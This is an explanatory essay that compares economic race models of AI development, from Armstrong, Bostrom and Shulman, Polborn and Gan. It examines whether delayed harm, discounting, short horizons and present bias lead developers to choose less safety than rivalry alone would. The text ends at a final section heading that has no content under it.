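# Immediate prizes and delayed harm in models of the AI race

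## When the prize and the harm arrive in models of an AI race

In an AI race, companies or countries compete to be the first to build an AI system with some new level of ability. The winner may gain large profits, market dominance or military power. Moving fast can also mean less testing and less research into controlling the system, which raises the chance of an accident or something much worse. The reward and the harm can arrive at different times. A company can earn money from a new system, and its founders can sell shares at a high price, in the year the system appears, while a disaster that more careful work would have prevented might come ten years later.

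People usually give less weight to distant losses, so the delay between the prize and the harm could be one reason developers neglect safety. Researchers disagree about how much the delay matters. Some think it lowers the safety developers choose even on its own, while others blame rivalry almost entirely. Some hold that patience matters only when the danger grows over time, and some argue that the causation runs the other way, with danger making people impatient.

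Much of this argument relies on race models, which are mathematical models in which developers compete to reach an AI capability first and choose how much safety or speed to accept. The modeler specifies what a developer gains by winning and how its choice of safety changes both its chance of winning and the chance of harm. The modeler then works out what developers would choose if each pursued its own interest. The inputs are mostly illustrative, so these models are better at showing the direction of a cause's effect than at estimating how likely a disaster is.

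### Basic terms

The prize is what a developer gains by winning, either as one payment or as a stream of profits. The delay is the time between collecting the prize and suffering the harm caused by skimping on safety.

A discount rate is how much less a decision-maker values a gain or loss for each year it is delayed. At 10% a year, a loss of $100 million due next year counts as about $91 million today. The discount factor is the fraction of its full weight that a delayed gain or loss keeps. Over ten years at 10% it is 0.39, so a $100 million loss ten years away counts as $39 million today. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a rate of 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year, at which the same loss would count as $74 million.

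A horizon is the time after which a decision-maker ignores all gains and losses. An executive who will leave in five years and cares about nothing later would count harm in year four but ignore harm in year six. Discounting, by contrast, gradually reduces the weight given to a loss the later it arrives.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. The total is slightly less than 12% because each month's risk applies only if the earlier months passed without a catastrophe.

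Who bears the harm also matters. Private loss is the part of the harm that falls on the developer making the choice. If an accident does $50 billion of damage and the developer bears $2 billion of it through compensation and lost business, its private loss is $2 billion. Shared harm falls on every competitor, whoever caused it. If a disaster costs each of three companies $2 billion, a careful company loses as much as a careless one.

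The contest is the part of a race model in which a developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of the prize, at the others' expense. Two equal developers might each have a 50% chance, and if one hurries the odds might move to 60% and 40%. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that two companies each expect a payoff of 5 if both are careful and 3 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it expects 6 and the careful one expects 1. Both being fast is an equilibrium, because a company that turned careful alone would drop from 3 to 1. If both were careful, either could move from 5 to 6 by speeding up, so that is not an equilibrium. The companies therefore end up with 3 each, although each would get 5 if both were careful.

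### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Many later race models start from the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In that model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

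The outcome for everyone then depends on the winner's safety, s, and the loser's precautions have no effect. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has capability 0.9 and safety 0.6, for a score of 0.3, and its rival has capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, for a score of 0.5. The rival wins even though it is less capable and less safe, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

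A successful project is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI, and at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, where losing to a rival is 40% as bad as a disaster and so is worth 0.6.

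How much safety do the teams choose? The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es, and the expected gain from the cut is ε × es/μ. Against this, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n. Setting gain equal to cost gives the equilibrium level of safety:

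s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same settings, each chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the two teams choose total safety and the five teams choose 0.5. In the two-team case with full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's.

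The scores determine who builds the AI first but not when. Success or disaster follows as soon as the AI exists, so the winner never receives a prize that it would keep after a later disaster.

Suppose we add time preference to the model, with the AI ten years away and every team discounting at 10% a year. The gain and the loss from trimming safety both shrink to 39% of their size, so the equilibrium is still μ/(en). Perfectly patient teams would skimp exactly as much as impatient ones. Impatience might still do damage in a model with a different arrangement of payoffs, but in this one rivals and enmity are enough to make teams skimp.

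### Three arrangements in time

Race models differ in when the harm occurs. It can come before the prize, at the same time, or after the developer has collected the prize and can keep it. It can also cut short a stream of profits.

In models where developers make a single choice, harm usually arrives before or with the prize. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyzes a contest in which each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. If the loosest choice crosses an unknown threshold, every player gets −1 and nobody wins the prize. Otherwise one player wins it, and looser restrictions improve a player's odds. The danger depends on the most reckless player in this model and on the winner in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the timing and the lesson about discounting are the same. If a technical edge is decisive enough, every player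 drops all restraint, even when the prize is tiny compared with the loss.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) keeps the older payoffs almost unchanged, with a safe win worth 1 and a safe loss worth 1 minus the size of the winner's advantage. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. When the number of firms exceeds a certain threshold, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The same logic appears in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic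 Risk* (2025), where the catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when players move.

Gan's model contains real dates but still belongs here, because a catastrophe on the way to superhuman AI destroys the stake that each company would have received when it arrived, and Gan assumes that the danger ends then.

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), "time-scale" means the number of rounds of development needed to reach the prize, so it measures the length of the race and not the delay of harm. Developers also earn a little in every round, and at a 60% risk of a setback, Han and colleagues find that unsafe developers take over in short races and safe ones in long races. This result doesn't depend on patience, because they average payoffs over the rounds without discounting. In their example, the prize is 10,000, the market is worth 4 a round, safety costs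 1 a round and unsafe work goes 1.5 times as fast. If nobody detects unsafe work, a developer facing a safe rival in a 100-round race averages 51 a round by working safely and 61 by working unsafely. Over a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to the average, and the figures become about 1.01 and 0.97. Han and colleagues describe the setback as something that happens during the race, but their formula multiplies the whole payoff, including earlier earnings, by one minus the risk. That amounts to settling the risk once, at the end, so a longer race delays the prize and the harm together.

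Experiments with this kind of game show why timing alone is a poor guide. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development each round. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved the player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but they also built up a private risk. This risk was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, and applied only to a player who won or tied. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the game, describes this cost as one that "enters later". It does come after the round payments, but a bad draw at the end wipes out both the prize and everything the winner earned along the way, so no player can secure the money before facing the harm.

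When harm ends a continuing stream of profits, a developer keeps what it has already earned. Imagine a prize that pays $10 million at the end of each year for ten years, and a disaster just after the fifth payment. The developer loses half of the money, but at a discount rate of 10%, the lost payments make up only 38% of what the stream was worth at the start, because they were the most distant. Discounting makes the loss smaller, but it also reduces the value of the later profits that a developer might race to obtain, and which effect is larger depends on the details. Fudenberg and Koh use this arrangement in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where disaster ends the profits of two competing firms. The later paper includes a lag before deployment, but the lag delays profit and risk equally, so it doesn't separate them in time.

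The full mismatch exists only when harm follows a prize that the developer has already collected. Write P for the chance of winning, B for the prize, q for the chance of harm, L for the private loss and δ for the discount factor over the delay. The developer's expected payoff is then

P × B − δ × q × L

and the discount factor touches only the loss. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues it multiplied everything and dropped out. Here it stays. With a 20% chance of a $100 million private loss, the expected loss is $20 million if the harm is immediate, less than $8 million if it comes after ten years at a 10% discount rate, and nothing at all for a founder whose horizon is five years.

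Policy writing often describes this situation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. These are separate problems, and it is easy to blame delay for the effects of the others. If a harm fell entirely on outsiders, a purely self-interested developer would have no reason to take care even if the harm occurred the next day, because L would be zero and discounting would not change it.

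Few published race models, if any, have this third form. One likely reason is that modelers tend to think of extinction or loss of control, which seem to destroy the prize along with everything else. But such a disaster destroys only what is left of the prize. For example, a founder who sold their company ten years before the disaster would have had ten years' use of the money.

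## The view that delayed harm leads developers to choose less safety

A founder who sells a company before its system does any damage has little selfish reason to pay for safety. Several researchers think a milder version of this problem affects the whole AI industry. The works that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite on this point in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* come from outside AI: a book on environmental policy, a review of tobacco regulation and a paper on short-termism and the financial crisis. Tobacco is a close parallel in timing, because a cigarette company is paid at the time of sale and the smoker may fall ill decades later.

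The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), makes the economic argument more directly. When the consequences of an action come much later, companies may spend too little on prevention, because they pay for it now and the benefits are distant and uncertain. The report acknowledges in the same passage that there is little empirical evidence on the question. It also suggests that a company that thinks about the long term might behave better, because a risky release could make its users stop trusting it.

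Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a company with a long enough horizon, which will deal repeatedly with the same customers and regulators, should find that responsible development is in its own interest. By the same reasoning, a company that ignores those future dealings loses this reason to be careful.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a law paper about whether insurers could make AI developers safer, explains why developers would neglect some kinds of safety more than others. Chatbots that invent facts annoy customers right away, so a company that fixes the problem gains business. Work to prevent rare catastrophes brings no such reliable advantage. It might serve a company's long-term interests, but a start-up under pressure to raise revenue quickly may not be able to wait. The paper also quotes John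 Downer's book *Rational Accidents* (2024), which argues that managers hold their posts for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, so it is hard to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

These accounts combine delay with other problems. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, for example, society learns about the dangers of a new technology over time and should adopt it gradually. Businesses adopt it inefficiently because they don't bear all of the damage. To isolate the effect of delay, we need to hold the developer's share of the harm fixed and change only when the harm occurs.

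### A two-developer example

The following example is an original illustration and not a published model. Two developers, i and j, each choose a probability of disaster between 0 and 1, written x_i and x_j. This is the chance that a developer's system will cause a disaster if that developer wins. Accepting more danger saves time, so developer i wins with probability

1/2 + (x_i − x_j)/2

If i accepts a 30% chance of disaster and j accepts 10%, i wins 60% of the time.

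The winner collects a prize B at once and keeps it whatever happens later. If the winner's system causes a disaster, each developer loses D after L years. Both developers discount at a yearly rate r, so the present value of the loss is dD, where d = exp(−rL) is the discount factor. This formula assumes continuous compounding, so d is slightly smaller than it would be with yearly compounding (0.37 instead of 0.39 over ten years at 10%).

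Suppose that i raises x_i by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/2, which is worth εB/2. The chance of disaster changes for two reasons. First, i's own system is now more dangerous, which matters if i wins. Second, i is more likely to win in j's place, which matters if one of them is more dangerous than the other. Together these raise the chance of disaster by ε(1/2 + x_i − x_j), and each unit of that chance costs i the amount dD. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives i's best response to its rival:

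x_i = x_j + (B − dD)/(2dD)

Each developer's choice must lie between 0 and 1. If dD is larger than B, the last term is negative, so each developer wants to be somewhat safer than the other. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which is full safety. If dD is smaller than B, each wants to be somewhat more reckless than the other, and both end up at 1, where disaster is certain.

Suppose the loss is a quarter larger than the prize, so D = 1.25B. If the harm is immediate, both developers choose full safety. They abandon safety once d falls below 0.8, which takes a delay of 7.4 years at a discount rate of 3%, 2.2 years at 10% and 1.1 years at 20%. The severity of the disaster and the strength of the rivalry stay the same, so the delay alone causes the change.

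The sudden switch from full safety to none when a date moves by a month is unrealistic for any company. It depends on two simplifications, and relaxing either one makes the change gradual.

One assumption is that both developers suffer equally. If only the winner suffers, the equilibrium is x = B/(dD) − 1, again limited to values between 0 and 1. At a 10% discount rate, developers still start to reduce safety when the delay exceeds 2.2 years. But with a five-year delay each accepts a 32% chance of disaster, and they abandon safety completely only when the delay reaches 9.2 years. Safety declines more slowly because winning becomes less attractive as the winner's system gets more dangerous, and the loser now escapes the harm.

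The other simplification is the linear form, in which each extra bit of speed adds the same amount of danger. Suppose instead that each developer chooses a speed s between 0 and 1, that speed affects the odds of winning just as x did, and that the chance of disaster is s². Each extra bit of speed then adds more danger than the last. If both developers suffer from a disaster, each chooses s = B/(2dD), up to the maximum of 1. With D = 1.25B and a 10% discount rate, the chance of disaster is 16% when harm is immediate, 43% when it comes after five years, and 100% when it comes after 9.2 years. The exact switching dates therefore mean little, but a longer delay reduces safety in all three versions.

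### Leaving the job, fixed horizons and present bias

The people who make safety decisions may have moved on before any harm occurs. Suppose an executive has a constant chance λ per year of leaving, and stops caring about the company's losses after that. The chance of still being there after L years is exp(−λL), so the executive values the loss at exp(−(r + λ)L) × D. The chance of leaving adds to the discount rate. With r at 3% and λ at 20%, an average stay of five years, the total is 23%. In the example with D = 1.25B, the executive would give up on safety once the delay between prize and harm reached a little less than a year, instead of 7.4 years.

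How long executives actually stay is an empirical question. The calculation also assumes that harm occurring after they leave won't affect them. This is roughly true of a fine or a fall in profits if they have sold their shares, but a retired executive could still die in a global disaster.

A manager who considers only outcomes before a fixed horizon ignores any harm that comes after it, so making a later disaster a thousand times worse would not change the manager's decision.

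Present bias gives the present extra weight, on top of ordinary discounting. Economists often model it by multiplying the value of everything that happens later by a number β between 0 and 1. In the two-developer example, the developers then compare the prize with βdD. At a 10% discount rate and a β of 0.9, they abandon safety if the harm is delayed by more than 1.2 years, compared with 2.2 years without present bias. If β is below 0.8, they abandon it however short the delay is. *The Engine of Foreclosure*, an online essay, argues that this bias starts with individuals, who have short careers and immediate worries, and then becomes part of institutions through quarterly earnings reports and election cycles.

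But present bias leads developers to choose less safety only if the prize counts as immediate. When the prize and the harm are both in the future, β shrinks them equally and doesn't affect how they compare. Present bias can even slow a race down. *Chasing Contests* (2024) uses it to represent short-termism on a company's board, where some members favor long-term research and others want revenue now. The effort comes first and the reward for a breakthrough comes later, so a company with a lower β has less reason to invest. AI developers also spend heavily today for later profits. Present bias is more likely to harm safety at release, when a bonus or a jump in the share price is close.

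That can make a developer break its own plans. Take D = 1.25B again, with β at 0.7, a discount rate of 3% and harm one year after the launch. Well before the launch, β affects both sides equally, so the developer compares the prize with a loss of 1.21B and plans for full safety. On the day of the launch, β reduces only the loss, because the prize is immediate. The loss now counts as only 0.85B, so the developer abandons a plan it may have made sincerely.

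*Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* (Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern, 2020) models people with present bias, who put off the hard parts of a task and end up spending far more effort than they needed to. In a wide range of settings, a small amount of competition between two such people to finish first can reduce the wasted effort. I doubt that this carries over to AI safety, because these competitors benefit from being hurried, and hurry is what makes an AI race dangerous.

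### Whether the most short-sighted developer sets the level for everyone

Suppose now that the developers are no longer equally patient, and one discounts at 3% while the other discounts at 10%. Harm comes after five years, and D is still 1.25B. Two developers at 3% would both choose full safety, but a patient developer facing an impatient rival accepts a 96% chance of disaster, and the rival accepts 100%. The patient developer still wants to be only slightly safer than its rival, so as the rival chooses more danger, the patient developer does too.

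A much larger loss weakens this effect without removing it. When D is 100 times the prize, an impatient developer with a horizon of four years ignores the harm and chooses 100%, while the patient one accepts a chance of about 51%. If the patient developer chose full safety, it would have no chance of winning, and its reckless rival would be certain to win and cause a disaster. Accepting some danger reduces the overall chance of disaster to about seven in eight.

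In Polborn's model, all players end up with equally strict restrictions, at least in equilibria where nobody chooses at random. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a more careful player can loosen its own to match them without adding to the danger, and doing so improves its odds of winning. Careful players therefore match reckless ones even if they care much less about the prize. The player that values winning most, relative to the loss from a catastrophe, determines which levels of restriction can be an equilibrium.

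Polborn's model has no delay or discounting, but we can use it to see what a short-sighted player would do. Write π for the value of the prize divided by the loss from a catastrophe. A developer that gives the catastrophe only a fifth of its full weight behaves like one whose π is five times as large. Polborn works through a case in which danger rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, and each player's share of the total chance of winning depends on its looseness raised to a power α, so a higher α makes a technical edge more decisive. In the safest equilibrium with N players, the chance of a catastrophe is

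1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

With two players, α = 3 and π = 0.1, this comes to about 7%. If one player gives the catastrophe a fifth as much weight, that player's π becomes 0.5 and the chance of a catastrophe rises to 23%. The other player is as patient as before but still ends up with the same loose restrictions.

These figures assume that a catastrophe destroys the prize, as it does in Polborn's model. If the harm comes much later, the winner has already collected the prize and keeps it. Recalculating on that assumption gives 7.5% when both players are patient and 37.5% when one is short-sighted. The risk of losing the prize gave the short-sighted player a reason to be careful, however little it cared about the distant future, and delayed harm removes that reason.

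Adding competitors has two opposite effects on safety. Polborn finds that, when no player values the prize more than it fears a catastrophe, adding players makes the safest equilibrium safer, because one player's extra recklessness does less to change who wins. With five patient players instead of two, the chance of a catastrophe falls from about 7% to 4.5%. But five companies are more likely than two to include a very short-sighted one. If one of the five gives the catastrophe only a fifth of the weight that the patient players give it, the chance rises to 18%.

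The result that one player sets the level for everyone depends on Polborn's assumption that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If recklessness requires expensive investment, players who care much less about winning may hold back. The most reckless player also may not be the one with the shortest horizon, since a patient government that badly wants to win a war could have a high π too.

### The objection from very large losses

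The examples above mostly use a loss only slightly larger than the prize, and this makes discounting look powerful. For a catastrophe, the loss may be many times larger. The delay that removes caution in the two-developer example is ln(D/B)/r, which gives these values in years:

| Loss D as a multiple of the prize B | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 10% | Discount rate 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
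| 1.25 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 23 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 77 | 23 | 12 |
| 100 | 154 | 46 | 23 |

If D is 100 times B, a developer with a 10% discount rate stays fully careful unless the harm is more than 46 years away. With a 3% discount rate and a 20% yearly chance of leaving the job, the harm must still be 20 years away before the developer becomes less careful. Present bias also gives this view little support, because when the delay is very short, β would have to be below 0.01 to remove caution.

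Ratios of this size are reasonable from society's point of view. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* notes that US agencies routinely value a life at around $10 million or more when they set safety policy. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, which is 3,400 times a prize of $1 trillion. Individuals also fear catastrophe more than they want to win. Polborn remarks that almost everyone would refuse a fair coin toss between winning the prize and triggering a catastrophe, however large the prize.

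I think this objection defeats the simplest form of the view, in which ordinary discounting alone makes developers neglect catastrophes a few years away. The view survives if something else keeps developers from counting the full loss, such as a fixed horizon that ends before the harm occurs or a limit on what they can lose.

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, a newsletter essay, illustrates such a limit with a company worth $800 billion that causes $5 trillion of damage. The essay assumes that the company would go bankrupt at about $400 billion in claims, because it would lose much of its value along with its reputation. Any larger claim has the same effect on its owners. If the prize is worth $320 billion, the full damage is more than 15 times the prize, and at a 10% discount rate it would take a delay of 27 years to remove caution. But the owners' loss is only 1.25 times the prize,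 so a delay of 2.2 years is enough. Fudenberg and Koh build a similar limit into their model, where a disaster costs each firm only its own future profits.

How much this limit matters in practice is disputed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it, while several start-ups might have gone bankrupt. The paper concludes that other problems matter more, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI probably would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. But the $5 trillion in the newsletter's example is 250 times as much, and would bankrupt any of these companies.

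The risk of bankruptcy can also make owners more careful, since they would lose all the profits the company would have earned later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the effect depends on what is most likely to ruin the company. The company may take more care than is efficient if the main threat is the cost of an accident, but it takes less if the main threat is low profits, because money spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer. A start-up that will run out of money next year unless it releases a new system faces the second threat, so its horizon is short even if its founders are patient and plan to stay for decades.

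People may also ignore a large potential loss because it is unlikely. The same paper reviews research showing that people sometimes treat very small probabilities as zero, and that managers have similar biases to consumers. Older companies in industries that have already had catastrophes tend to manage such risks better. Ignoring small probabilities would make an AI developer careless about a disaster next week as well as one in ten years, so this bias supports the prediction that developers will choose too little safety, but not the claim that delay is the cause.

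The prize, B, may also be larger than it looks. Leaders of AI companies often talk as if whoever builds AGI first will decide the future of humanity. If they believe this, then B is enormous as well as the harm, D, and the ratio between them could be close to 1 even for an extinction-level disaster. Ordinary discounting over a few years could then again be enough to make developers choose less safety.

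In a more radical reply to the objection, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that once a race is under way, the size of a shared loss doesn't deter developers at all, whatever their discount rates, because waiting doesn't protect them from a rival's disaster. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race begins, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Discounting that harm would give the same condition as in the two-developer example, where both developers choose full safety if dD is greater than B. Patience can therefore make a difference only where a developer's own restraint lowers the chance of disaster. Gan allows for both patience and rivalry by dividing the pressure to race into parts due to discounting, harm to others and the contest, and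 calculating the size of each.

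## The view that rivalry matters more than timing

Gan calculates that three AI companies would finish a stretch of development in 18 months as rivals, but would take 69 months if they agreed to slow down together. They would discount the future at the same rate in both cases, so on this view impatience plays a small part in the neglect of safety. The main causes are that each company wants to beat the others and ignores the losses it imposes on them.

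Gan's model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each AI lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A larger share shortens the takeoff, but less than proportionally. Halving the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.1 months, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing.

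A catastrophe at any lab during this period destroys what every lab would have received at the end. Otherwise, each lab ends up with a valuable business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving before its rivals improves a lab's chance of that prize.

### The value of a month of delay

In this model, delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before the AI reaches each new level of ability, but it also exposes everyone for longer to systems that are already dangerous. Gan measures the net effect with cumulative hazard, H, the hazard rate added up over the whole takeoff period. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H.

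At full speed, H is 1.39 and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Another month would lower H by about 0.108 through extra learning and raise it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. The net reduction, V, is therefore about 0.083, which Gan writes as 8.3% a month. The extra month would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

V is smaller at slower speeds, because slower labs have less hazard left to remove. Labs therefore slow down until another month would remove too little hazard to justify the wait. Gan calls the minimum reduction that justifies waiting the hurdle, so a lab with a high hurdle develops quickly. The case for slowing down depends on safety researchers using the time well. If they learned nothing during a delay, V would be negative in Gan's calibration, and even cooperating labs would have no reason to wait.

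### The three hurdles

Under a common rule, all labs use the same research share, the one that maximizes their total payoff. Another month of delay postpones that payoff, which reduces its value by r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. The delay doesn't change any lab's chance of the prize, because they all arrive together. The labs accept the delay if V is at least r.

Now suppose that each of N labs chooses alone, but a lottery decides who gets the prize, so there is no contest. If one lab delays by a month, the industry's hazard falls by only V/N, since the other labs don't slow down. The lab accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r, so its hurdle for V is Nr, or 0.75% with three labs. Its rivals would also be safer if it waited, but it ignores that benefit.

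In a real race, speed also affects who wins. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ), where κ measures how decisive a lead is. At Gan's value of 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, instead of a third. If the prize makes up a fraction f of everything the labs stand to receive, the hurdle for a racing lab is

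Nr + κ(N − 1)f

With three labs and f at one half, this is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

To illustrate the hurdle with invented amounts, suppose that each surviving lab has a business worth $100 billion and the winner gets another $300 billion. With equal chances, each lab expects $200 billion. If one lab delays by a month, discounting costs it $0.5 billion. Its chance of winning also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs it $5 billion. When V is 8.25%, its delay lowers the industry's hazard by 2.75%, which is worth $5.5 billion to it. This benefit equals the total cost of the delay, so the lab doesn't slow down any further.

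Gan's results for three labs are as follows:

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Labs under the common rule almost stop capability research at first and let their chips accumulate while safety research continues.

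By the same numbers, patience would do little to help the racing labs. If they didn't discount at all, their hurdle would fall only from 8.25% to 7.5%. In Gan's figures, a hurdle of about 6.8% corresponds to a 66% chance of catastrophe, so perfectly patient racers would still face a chance between 66% and 75%. Removing the contest while leaving their impatience unchanged would reduce the chance to 12%.

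Gan's treatment of open source supports the same point. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring every lab closer to the finish. The hurdle would fall back to r, so labs would develop at the pace of the common rule even if they were just as impatient as before. In practice, publication is slower and less complete.

### Why the contest explains 91% or 39% of the gap

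The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule. Gan attributes this gap to the contest and to each lab's neglect of its rivals' losses. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap.

Suppose instead that each lab first counts all the hazard its own research adds. Its hurdle falls to a third of its earlier level, 2.75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. Removing the contest then lowers that chance to 6%, so the contest now accounts for only 39% of the gap.

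The answers differ because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it adds needs a reduction three times as large before it will wait. The contest raises the required reduction by 2.5 points for a lab that counts all of its hazard and by 7.5 points for one that counts a third. Much of the danger needs both causes, so it disappears when Gan removes the first one, whichever that is. The contest's share averages 65% over the two orders. If Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%.

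The labs discount at 0.25% a month in every case, including under the common rule, so these percentages don't measure the effect of rivalry against that of impatience. The 91% in Gan's calculation therefore doesn't imply that timing accounts for at most 9% of the danger.

### What happens at higher discount rates

Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability and chooses the κ that produces this behavior, rather than estimating κ from evidence about how much a lead helps AI companies. Discounting and the neglect of rivals' losses account for 0.75 points of the 8.25-point hurdle, and the contest has to account for the rest. If labs were more impatient, the contest would have to account for less.

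A discount rate of 20% a year is about 1.67% a month, so with three labs Nr would supply 5 of the 8.25 points in the racing hurdle, and the contest would need to supply only 3.25. A one-year lead would then multiply a lab's odds by about 1.5 instead of 2.5. At 33% a year (8.25% divided by 3 and multiplied by 12), Nr would reach the whole hurdle, and labs would race just as hard with no contest at all.

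Few large companies would discount their own profits at 33% a year, but the rate needed to replace the contest is much lower if the race is less dangerous. In Gan's 25% case, the racing hurdle is only 1.7% a month, which a discount rate of about 7% a year would reach. If the full-speed chance is below about 12%, even Gan's 3% rate makes labs race as hard as assumed without any contest. The claim that rivalry matters far more than patience is therefore strongest for people who think the race is extremely dangerous.

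Impatience also does more damage when labs choose separately. An increase in r raises the hurdle by the same amount under a common rule, but by three times as much for three separate labs. At an r of 33% a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 33% under a common rule and 75% with separate labs and no contest. Even with labs this impatient, more than half of the danger in the separate case would arise because each lab ignores the others' losses.

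### Adding delayed harm to Gan's model

Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, reasoning that an AI still under control at that point could help to control its successors. So in the model, nobody can collect the prize and suffer the harm years later. Discounting makes the labs eager to get the prize sooner, but unlike in the two-developer example, it never makes the harm look small compared with the prize.

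The following extension is an original calculation. Suppose that each lab keeps whatever it receives at the end of takeoff. If the takeoff has made a catastrophe inevitable, it happens some years later and costs each lab as much as the lab received. Write P for the chance of catastrophe and d for the discount factor over the delay. An extra unit of hazard now matters less to the labs than it did in Gan's model, by the factor

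w = d(1 − P)/(1 − dP)

The labs therefore compare wV, rather than V, with their hurdle. With no delay, d and w are both 1, and the results match Gan's.

This table gives the chance of catastrophe for three labs. Several figures interpolate between results that Gan reports, so they are approximate.

| Yearly discount rate | Common rule, harm before the prize | No contest, harm before the prize | Common rule, harm ten years later | No contest, harm ten years later |
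|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 6% | 12% | 7% | 15% |
| 10% | 13% | 30% | 36% | 81% |
| 20% | 22% | 53% | 81% | 81% |
| 33% | 33% | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The chance stops at 81% because every lab in the model must keep 5% of its computing power for safety research, which limits how fast it can go.

At Gan's discount rate, a ten-year delay makes little difference. It raises the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 15% without a contest and from 75% to 81% in the full race, so rivalry is still the main cause. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the same delay raises the chance from 30% to 81% without a contest, so removing the contest would no longer help. At 20%, even labs that followed a common rule would go as fast as they could, because the rule maximizes their own payoffs and most of the harm comes too late to affect them.

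A larger loss would weaken this effect, as it did in the two-developer example. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss to each lab of 2.7 times what it had received would cancel the effect of the ten-year delay. The chance of catastrophe would then return to 13% under the common rule and 30% without a contest. Gan's ranking of the causes therefore depends on a low discount rate, harm that comes soon, or a private loss several times larger than the gain.

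### Why a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision to go first

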